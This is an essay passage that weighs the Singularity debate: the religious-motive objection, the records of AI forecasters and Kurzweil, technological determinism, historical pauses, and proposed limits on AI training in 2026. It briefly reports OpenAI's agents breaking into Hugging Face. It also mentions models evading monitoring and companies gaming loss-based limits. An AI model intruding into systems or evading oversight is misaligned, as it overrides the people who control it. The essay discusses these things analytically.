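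Time will also help to show whether the speed-up is a single jump or a loop. If AI assistance compounds, Anthropic's models should go from improving at twice their old pace to four times, and this second doubling should take less time than the first. If they are still improving at twice the old pace at the end of 2027, nostalgebraist's single jump will look like the better explanation. Anyone making the comparison would have to allow for changes in spending on chips, because a company that buys enough of them can speed up without a loop, and a shortage can mask a loop that exists. They would also need tests that still work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most important for automated research are becoming harder to assess as they grow.

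## Does a religious pattern count against a forecast?

No measurement that could settle the dispute about self-improvement depends on why people believe in it. Horgan and Gray still treated a religious motive as a reason to doubt the forecast. In its simplest form, this objection is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it.

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". The idea somewhat resembled Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, thought that religion explained its appeal. In 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and most cosmologists came to accept what Hoyle had called the Big Bang. Lemaître's priesthood was not evidence for or against the theory.

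### When a motive weakens testimony

The objection is stronger when it concerns testimony. If people long to escape death or fear machines so much that they would expect a Singularity whether or not one was coming, their belief isn't evidence either way.

Suppose you think the forecast has a 20% chance of being true, and then learn that a well-informed stranger believes it. The table uses invented numbers and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to calculate the new chance.

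| The stranger | Would believe it if true | Would believe it if false | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Wishful | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Equally likely to be either | 80% | 50% | 29% |

The careful stranger's belief raises the chance from 20% to 50%, since (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5. A wishful believer leaves the chance at 20%, and so would a thousand of them. To lower it, a critic would have to show that people are more likely to believe in the Singularity when it is not coming, which is a much odder claim than that their belief is wishful.

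An experimental result that is four times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false would raise a 20% probability to 50%, even if everyone who cites the result longs for immortality. That motive means their testimony adds no evidence for the forecast, but it doesn't weaken independent evidence.

A critic must also show that the motive produced the belief. Hofstadter came to expect superhuman AI although the idea terrified him, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. A critic could attribute his belief to fear instead, but a theory that uses hope to explain Kurzweil and fear to explain Hofstadter can explain any believer after the fact. It still doesn't explain why Hofstadter didn't change his mind until language models improved.

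### Bringsjord's charge of fideism

Two essays in a 2012 collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited, *Singularity Hypotheses*, argue that believers in the Singularity rely on faith. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord wrote one of them with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. They call believers fideists, people who think one should believe some things with little or no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Catholic theology the word is largely a term of abuse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

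1. The Singularity, like the miracles of Christianity, is weighty, unseen and distant in time.
2. People can believe in such an event on three bases. Rationalists have a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. Empiricists rely on what somebody has directly observed. Fideists have neither.
3. Nobody has observed a superhuman machine.
4. The main argument is Good's, as Chalmers restated it: people will create human-level AI, it will create something more intelligent, and that will create something vastly more intelligent. This is valid, but its premises are not even probable.
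5. Believers are therefore fideists.

Step 4 is the one that needs defending, and Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello give three arguments for it. One is that human minds might do more than ordinary computers can. Mathematicians have described idealised machines that complete infinitely many steps, and there is no contradiction in supposing that minds work this way. But an idea can be free of contradiction and still be very unlikely, like the idea that the Sun will vanish tomorrow. Michael Anissimov, a singularitarian who wrote one of the two published replies, said that decades of cognitive science suggest the brain works like an ordinary computer with many parts running at once.

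Their second defence rested on what anyone could see in 2012. They wrote that a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any computer, and that no machine could write programs for even the simple functions that beginners learn to program. Vinge, who wrote the other reply, thought computers of the time could probably write such programs. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so this evidence now favours the believers.

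They also complained that nobody had explained how a superhuman mind would differ from a human one. Perfect chess would not count, they argued, because people already know that examining every possible line of play would achieve it, and a machine that did so would merely be fast. But chess has vastly more possible games than the observable universe has atoms, so a machine that examined them all would be extraordinary. A beginner can also know that a grandmaster plays better without being able to say how. Vinge's minimum standard was a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and runs at a much higher speed.

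Vinge replied more broadly that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind some fideism in entrepreneurs, because without it we would lose or delay many innovations.

The rationalist standard in step 2 is in one way too easy to meet, because someone could satisfy it and still be wrong to expect a Singularity. If each of the three premises in Good's argument is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 34% likely.

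Bringsjord and his co-authors accept that the Singularity may happen anyway. In an earlier, harsher abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that people should not take the belief seriously unless they wanted to welcome it as "a religious view of the lowest order".

### Proudfoot on software immortality

In the other essay, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises what she calls techno-supernaturalism, the belief that people will live forever as software and that future machines will resurrect the dead. She draws the religious parallels, but most of her argument is about personal identity.

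Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is essentially a pattern, so you survive if your pattern does. Suppose that after your death two computers start running exact copies of your mind, B and C. If sharing your pattern makes someone you, then B and C are both you, so they are the same person. Yet B might live on the Internet while C explores a distant star. Moravec accepts that both copies are you at first but says they gradually become different people. Proudfoot answers that this brings the contradiction back, because if B and C begin as one person, and each remains the person it was, they cannot become two people.

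Upgrades cause a similar problem. If any change to the pattern creates a new person, an upgrade kills you. If small changes are harmless, a long series of them can produce someone who still counts as you but has almost nothing in common with you. Proudfoot considers treating "this is the same person" as partly true, but doubts that anyone was hoping to survive only in that partial sense.

She finds faith at two points. Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he was alive would not be him, yet he keeps the theory that implies it would be. Believers also assume that superhuman machines would want to resurrect us. The physicist Frank Tipler suggests that the machines would honour humans as their "ultimate parents", but humans show little gratitude to other primates.

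Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, agreed in his reply that techno-supernaturalism copies religion, but dismissed the puzzles about identity as "nitpicking", because identity is vague in ordinary life too. He considers himself the same person he was 40 years ago because his body and personality have continued without a break. He rejects resurrection as software because it would lack that continuity, but leaves room for technological immortality because gradually replacing his body with electronics could preserve the continuity.

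The copying problem would arise even if no religion had ever promised an afterlife. It is a serious difficulty for people who hope to live on as software, but it doesn't affect Good's machine, which doesn't need to contain anyone's mind.

Proudfoot adds a psychological explanation from terror management theory, which says that people reduce their terror of death by believing in some form of immortality. She notes that this doesn't show that the Singularity hypothesis is false. The theory looks weaker now than it did in 2012. Psychologists at 21 laboratories later repeated one of its standard experiments with more than 2,000 participants and found that thinking about death did not make people defend their worldview more strongly. Supporters of the theory dispute the analysis.

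### The comforts of disbelief

In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a blogger who writes as Singularity Utopia (2011) compares the religion charge to arguing that a car is a cheetah because both are fast. The objection is fair, since two things can share features without being the same. The blogger sees the Singularity as confidence in human skill, the opposite of faith in the supernatural. But in the same post the blogger promises that people will supersede God's hypothetical powers, and that promise invites the comparison with religion.

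The post also says that science fiction authors such as William Gibson, who had talked of a "Geek Rapture", feel threatened because reality is outdoing their stories. This is another debunking objection, and it is no better than the one it answers, because Gibson could be right even if he does feel threatened.

Amnon Eden, one of the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses*, says in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that critics who use phrases such as "rapture of the nerds" deny that there is anything to debate, when they have good arguments they could use instead. He thinks that critics often attack the plots of films, in which malevolent robots hunt people down, although researchers worry mainly about machines that are indifferent to us.

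Disbelief can be comforting too. A reader who commented on an assessment of Kurzweil's predictions said one motive was defensive pessimism, in which people expect little so that they avoid disappointment and don't look crazy to their friends. The belief that death gives life meaning, which Kurzweil calls a "deathist meme", could console someone who expects to die. Experts may also prefer to think that no machine will do their jobs.

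By the same arithmetic, if a sceptic would reject the forecast whatever the facts, their rejection leaves the chance at 20%. One side's motives may be stronger, but nobody has measured them, and it is easier to check who changes their mind when the evidence changes.

### End-times predictions or technology forecasts?

Every dated prediction of the end of the world has failed so far, and some predicted dates for the Singularity have also passed. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello list several, including 2021, which Yudkowsky gave in 1996. If these are the same kind of prediction as Lindsey's and Camping's, there is almost no reason to trust the next date.

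Technology forecasts have a better record than religious prophecies, though often not by much. The programmer Dan Luu scored well-known futurists in *futurist predictions* and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy, so forecasts with no basis in scripture can evidently be nearly as inaccurate as prophecies.

The right comparison for a forecast depends on what would cause the event. Lindsey's prediction required God to act on a date he had inferred from the Bible, so one failed date gives us reason to doubt others reached by the same method. Superintelligence requires engineers to succeed at something they are visibly working on, so predictions of it should be compared with other technology forecasts. The promise that people now in middle age will escape death is closer to those made for a long line of failed elixirs, although medicine could still fulfil it one day.

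Failed dates are also weaker evidence than they look when the predicted event has never happened before, because every attempt before the first success is a failure. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Someone counting flying machines in 1902 would have found many failures and no successes, but that record would have been useful mainly as a reason to doubt the next inventor's timetable.

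### What 95 dated predictions show

The most relevant comparison is with earlier predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Even so, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. This fits O'Sullivan's complaint about promises of AI within a couple of decades.

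Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

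Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly and counted predictions of AI in 10 to 25 years. These made up 54% of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. The habit is therefore real, but it varies by group and is strongest among people who had chosen to work on artificial general intelligence. People who publish predictions may also be unusually optimistic. In a survey from the early 1970s, which the collection counted as a single prediction, most computer scientists seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

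Armstrong and Sotala also tested Kevin Kelly's "Maes-Garreau law", which bears directly on the comparison with the rapture. Kelly proposed that forecasters place AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law failed the test.

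This doesn't rule out wishful thinking. Someone who hopes to be rescued would be happy with any date before their own death, and a forecaster under 60 who says "in 20 years" will usually expect to be alive then. A better test would be whether older forecasters choose nearer dates than younger ones.

If people keep predicting an event "in about 20 years", they will eventually be right, provided it ever happens. A 2010 forecast that AI was 16 to 25 years away pointed to 2026 to 2035, which now looks reasonable. If it proves correct, it will be weak evidence of skill, because people were making the same forecast in 1970. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), recommended much greater uncertainty about all dates, including distant ones, which would widen the range in both directions.

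### Kurzweil's score

Others can check Kurzweil's forecasting record. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, and Kurzweil graded his 2009 predictions generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he judged 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. In a different count, he credited himself with 127 out of 147.

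Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine people rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers judged, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports considerably worse results, with more than half rated clearly false.

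These percentages depend on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer scored this as two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for saying that most local roads would stay the same. Many of the predictions also depend on each other, so one mistake about computers can make a dozen of them wrong. Nobody knows what score a sensible person without Kurzweil's theory would have got.

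Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were much better on software than on hardware or biology. He expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, which have not arrived, but he also expected everyday machine translation and glasses that caption speech as people talk. Some of his predictions that had failed in 2019 have since come true. For example, he predicted that people would be starting to use automated personalities as teachers and companions, which looked far-fetched in 2019 and is ordinary now.

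His prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has also held up well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a stricter test, giving each judge two hours with every candidate. Still, many experts thought the forecast absurd in 2005, and it is now close to what some well-informed people expect.

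His forecast of life expectancy was much worse. He expected it to pass 100 by 2019, but in the United States it is about 79. A critic who suspects him of longing for immortality would predict this error. But he was also wrong about carbon nanotubes, which such a longing doesn't explain. He may simply overestimate how quickly physical things change.

### Confidence, dates and conduct

The gap between Kurzweil's 94% and the volunteers' 42% or 30% is a better reason to discount his confidence than any resemblance to Lindsey. The resemblance can still help us decide where to look for errors. If a forecast promises its believers eternal life, we should check the predicted date with special care and ask for evidence that doesn't come from people who hope to benefit. We should do the same for a forecast in which only its believers can save the world.

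What believers do when a predicted date passes also matters. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a group near Chicago that had expected a flood in December 1954. They reported that members became keener to win converts when no flood came. But a 2025 study of Festinger's papers found that most members soon gave up the belief. Some people who expect the Singularity have also revised their views. Yudkowsky, for example, long ago abandoned his date of 2021 and his youthful confidence that superintelligence would be good for us.

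How people act before the predicted date also matters. Some of Camping's followers spent their savings on advertising the rapture in 2011. In 2025 Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to be around. He will lose nothing if he is right, but even someone who thinks catastrophe is 80% likely gives themselves a one-in-five chance of growing old and needing money to live on. The comparison with Camping is a useful reminder to plan for being wrong, which people can do without deciding who is right.

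A religious pattern in a forecast doesn't help us judge what the machines can do. Whether one AI system can design a better one depends on algorithms, data and chips, and Kurzweil's feelings about death don't affect the answer.

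## Can a technology be given up?

Whether one AI system can design a better one is a technical question, but people have to decide to let it try, and the critics disagree about whether they could refuse. Technological determinists think they could not, because technology develops by its own logic. Kurzweil and Kaczynski both came close to this view. They agreed that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the rest, so Kurzweil wants to continue developing technology and build defences, while Kaczynski wanted to destroy the whole system. Joy thought people could give up dangerous research, and Lanier says that engineers, owners and users decide what machines do. Cory Doctorow, the novelist who co-wrote *The Rapture of the Nerds*, denies that AI is bound to dominate our lives.

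Neither Kurzweil nor Kaczynski was a complete determinist. Kurzweil accepts that researchers can give up particular designs, such as a replicator that survives in the wild. Kaczynski hoped that a small, committed group of revolutionaries might bring industrial society down. He therefore believed that people could end industrial society altogether but could not agree to leave one machine unbuilt, even though the latter seems easier.

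### The argument from competition

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political theorists Fisher and Severini trace how the arrival of transformative AI came to seem certain. In 1983 Vinge simply asserted that the Singularity would come, and wrote that the process leading to it was "not important". Ten years later he argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Kurzweil went further, extending his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe and calling the Singularity our "destiny".

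Bostrom rejected arguments of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced the old assumption, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also distances himself from the Singularity movement, but in *The Coming Wave* he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes as a result of demand, costs and incentives.

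Of these arguments, only the one from competition explains why people would fail to stop. It concerns what people choose when they expect others to choose the same, so it is not strictly determinism. A small example with invented payoffs shows how much depends on the details. Two companies can each stop or race, and the table shows the payoffs for one of them.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
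| Company stops | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 10p and racing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), so stopping is better when p is above one half. Reliable inspections might therefore be enough to get both companies to stop, because neither wants to race alone.

If the 8 were a 12, a company would gain by racing while its rival stood still. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, even though both companies would prefer both stopping to both racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that name for the AI companies' position. Inspections alone would not help here, but a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did. The original table should seem closer to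 the truth to someone who expects a race to kill everybody, and the second version to someone who expects the winner to control a superintelligence.

Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They think that admitting how uncertain the forecast is would give governments room to act. Doubt would weaken the claim of inevitability, but it wouldn't end a race by itself. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of a rival gaining a decisive military advantage might well race anyway. It would need some evidence that the rival was holding back before it did the same.

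Doctorow gives a different argument against inevitability. In Salon's interview *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he calls AI an ordinary technology, much like a plug-in for a word processor. He says it attracts investment because investors pay far more for shares in companies that are still growing. Technology companies that have run out of new customers therefore need a story about future growth, and replacing workers is an attractive one. He puts the resulting bubble at $1.4 trillion, twice its size when he wrote his latest book. He thinks critics who describe AI as extraordinary help Altman raise money. "I don't think we need a moratorium on AI," he says. He would rather burst the bubble and punish people who bomb hospitals, whether or not a machine chose the target.

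"Plug-in" is a poor description of a system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Doctorow's point about money is a better objection to determinism. Work on AI slowed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, when governments and companies lost faith in it and cut their funding. But they had not decided to renounce the technology, and funding returned when the results improved.

### The recombinant DNA pause

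In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally carry them, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

No law backed the request and nobody inspected laboratories, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. The following year, the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

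The pause lasted about seven months. It held because few laboratories had mastered the technique, several leading researchers had signed the letter, and everyone expected to resume soon. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the institutes had not yet certified under the rules. They destroyed the results and started again with approved material.

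Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can pause while they work out how to proceed safely. It is much weaker evidence that they can give up a technology, because nobody gave this one up. Regulators relaxed most of the rules within a few years, when the feared accidents did not happen, and diabetics now depend on insulin made with the technology.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

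Joy took hope from President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons since it came into force in 1975. Almost every country has joined it, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and secretly enlarged its weapons programme soon after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections,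 but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

A determinist can fairly describe the Soviet Union's pursuit of biological weapons after the United States gave them up as a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody could check for cheating. Yet the cheating brought the Soviet Union no obvious advantage. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers had doubted that biological weapons were much use on a battlefield. Kaczynski expected selection to eliminate any system that gives up a competitive advantage, but the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. Biological weapons had little to do with American survival or the Soviet collapse, though, and a superintelligence under its owner's control could matter far more.

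### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. She was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and within a year the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature. Dozens of countries now forbid doctors to create a cloned child, although the United States has no federal law against it.

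Almost thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A company called Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never produced any evidence. Governments enforce the bans through criminal law and the licensing of fertility clinics, but they have had little to enforce because demand is weak. Most cloned pregnancies in animals fail, and few people want a copy of themselves or a relative badly enough to take the risk. Animal cloning has continued. Scientists in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, and owners can pay around $50,000 to have a dog cloned.

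A single scientist can still break such a norm. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, which most of his colleagues considered far too dangerous. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to imitate him. This is some evidence against the idea that once one person crosses a line, everyone else must follow.

The most recent case is the mirror bacterium, which no one has built yet. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones, and its other molecules would be reversed too. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had previously hoped to build one, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that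 the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked laboratories not to build one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

The 38 scientists did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting medicines. This is close to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil recommended to Joy. The restraint relies on funders and colleagues, with little formal checking, and has been in place for only two years. The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to resist a real opportunity. Giving up a technology this early is easy, because no company and few careers depend on it.

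### How AI compares

| Technology | Cost | Visibility | Military or commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Within reach of a university laboratory | The few experts knew one another | Large commercial value, still to come |
| Biological weapons | Within reach of most states | Low, because vaccine plants use similar equipment | Doubtful for a state with nuclear weapons |
| Human cloning | Within reach of a skilled fertility clinic | Low until a child is born | Small |
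| Mirror bacteria | A long research programme | Fairly high, because few teams could attempt it | Small |
| Leading AI models | Billions of dollars to train, far less to copy | High for data centres, low for algorithms and stolen copies | Very large for both |

AI should be easier to police than biological weapons in one respect, because a secret AI project on the scale of Biopreparat would need hardware that governments can count. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips.

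That advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors who looked only for 100,000 chips would miss it. Governments would have to tighten a limit on chips every year or also restrain research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide.

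The difference in value is the determinist's best evidence. None of the four cases involved giving up something that was ready to use, legal to sell and worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The closest is the biologists' pause of 1974, which lasted seven months.

### The companies ask for limits

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a conditional ban on superintelligence but did not say how a government would recognise a forbidden project or who would inspect one. The leading companies continued as before for some months afterwards.

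Their public position changed in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Axios reports, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the main laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios noted in July that the government had already intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models. OpenAI then paused parts of its development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

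The White House chose a lighter approach. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

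In November Pachocki made a more specific proposal, that companies agree on "common limits", measured partly by perplexity, and promise not to cross one until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is replacing today's monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. He expects new and unpredictable abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. If it keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the recent rate, OpenAI will pass through that range in about seven weeks, so the companies would have to agree on the first limit quickly.

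Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention also left open who would check compliance and what would happen to violators.

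### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but found three faults with pretraining loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated.

1. Loss misses what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored only 137 for general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
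2. A company could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic says that flaws in some of its own training tasks contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan also points out, as Lorica reports, that companies could use the time before a limit was lifted to find better ways to train.

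Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more pieces, or tokens, per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.5, so the second seems closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would correct this. A crude limit might stop Anthropic's models first, so the company has some interest in opposing it, but anyone with the scores can check Kaplan's first objection.

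Kaplan also wants companies to track a model's general ability after all of its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and a company under pressure will find them easier to dispute than a single number.

### How much slowing is enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but not a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is the determinist's claim and "undesirable" is a value judgement, so evidence for one does not support the other. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be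 built safely. One company can evidently stop, so his doubt must be about whether everyone else would.

Anthropic has taken two small steps on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones.

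Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the slowdown Amodei proposes hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of models separate us from a dangerous one, as Häggström supposes, the waits will add up to twelve weeks.

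Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants America to pause first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as answering that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on chips. Both positions assume that policy can change the pace, but they differ over how much time safety needs, which nobody knows.

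### Laws and a proposed compact

Three bills in Congress would give some of these ideas legal force. All would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check models, with no binding federal safety standards |
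| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |

A company that may not sell a model can still use it to build the next one, so requiring a licence for release would not by itself interrupt Good's loop. The SAFE draft also covers internal use, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The draft is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. The Commerce Secretary could begin issuing emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft early in 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, more than halfway through the three years in Christiano's warning.

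An American law cannot bind laboratories in China. In the statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants its members, which include the United States and China, to accept a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The inclusion of independent checks is promising, because the Biological Weapons Convention had none. But Burnham has only outlined an agreement, and no other government is yet bound by it.

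### What would settle the question

The determinist claim that somebody will eventually build superintelligence can be tested only if it includes a date, because any period of restraint might end the following year. If the leading American and Chinese developers stayed below an agreed limit for five years, while their engineers knew how to cross it, customers or generals wanted them to, and inspectors could have detected a breach, that would be strong evidence against determinism. No earlier case meets all of these conditions.

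The determinist would have a strong case if countries adopted inspections and real penalties and a major developer crossed the limit anyway. The same would be true if companies raised each limit as soon as a model approached it, without first reaching the milestone they had promised. Altman and Brockman intend their limits to loosen over time, so a higher limit would count as a failure only if it came before the safeguards.

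Some outcomes would be weak evidence for either view. One company could pause for a few weeks whichever view is right, and if investors lost interest in AI, the slowdown would show that AI was no longer profitable. If somebody builds a superintelligence next year with no agreement in force, that will show only that people did not stop, though determinists will probably claim victory. Nobody will have tried the inspections and penalties that might have made stopping worthwhile.
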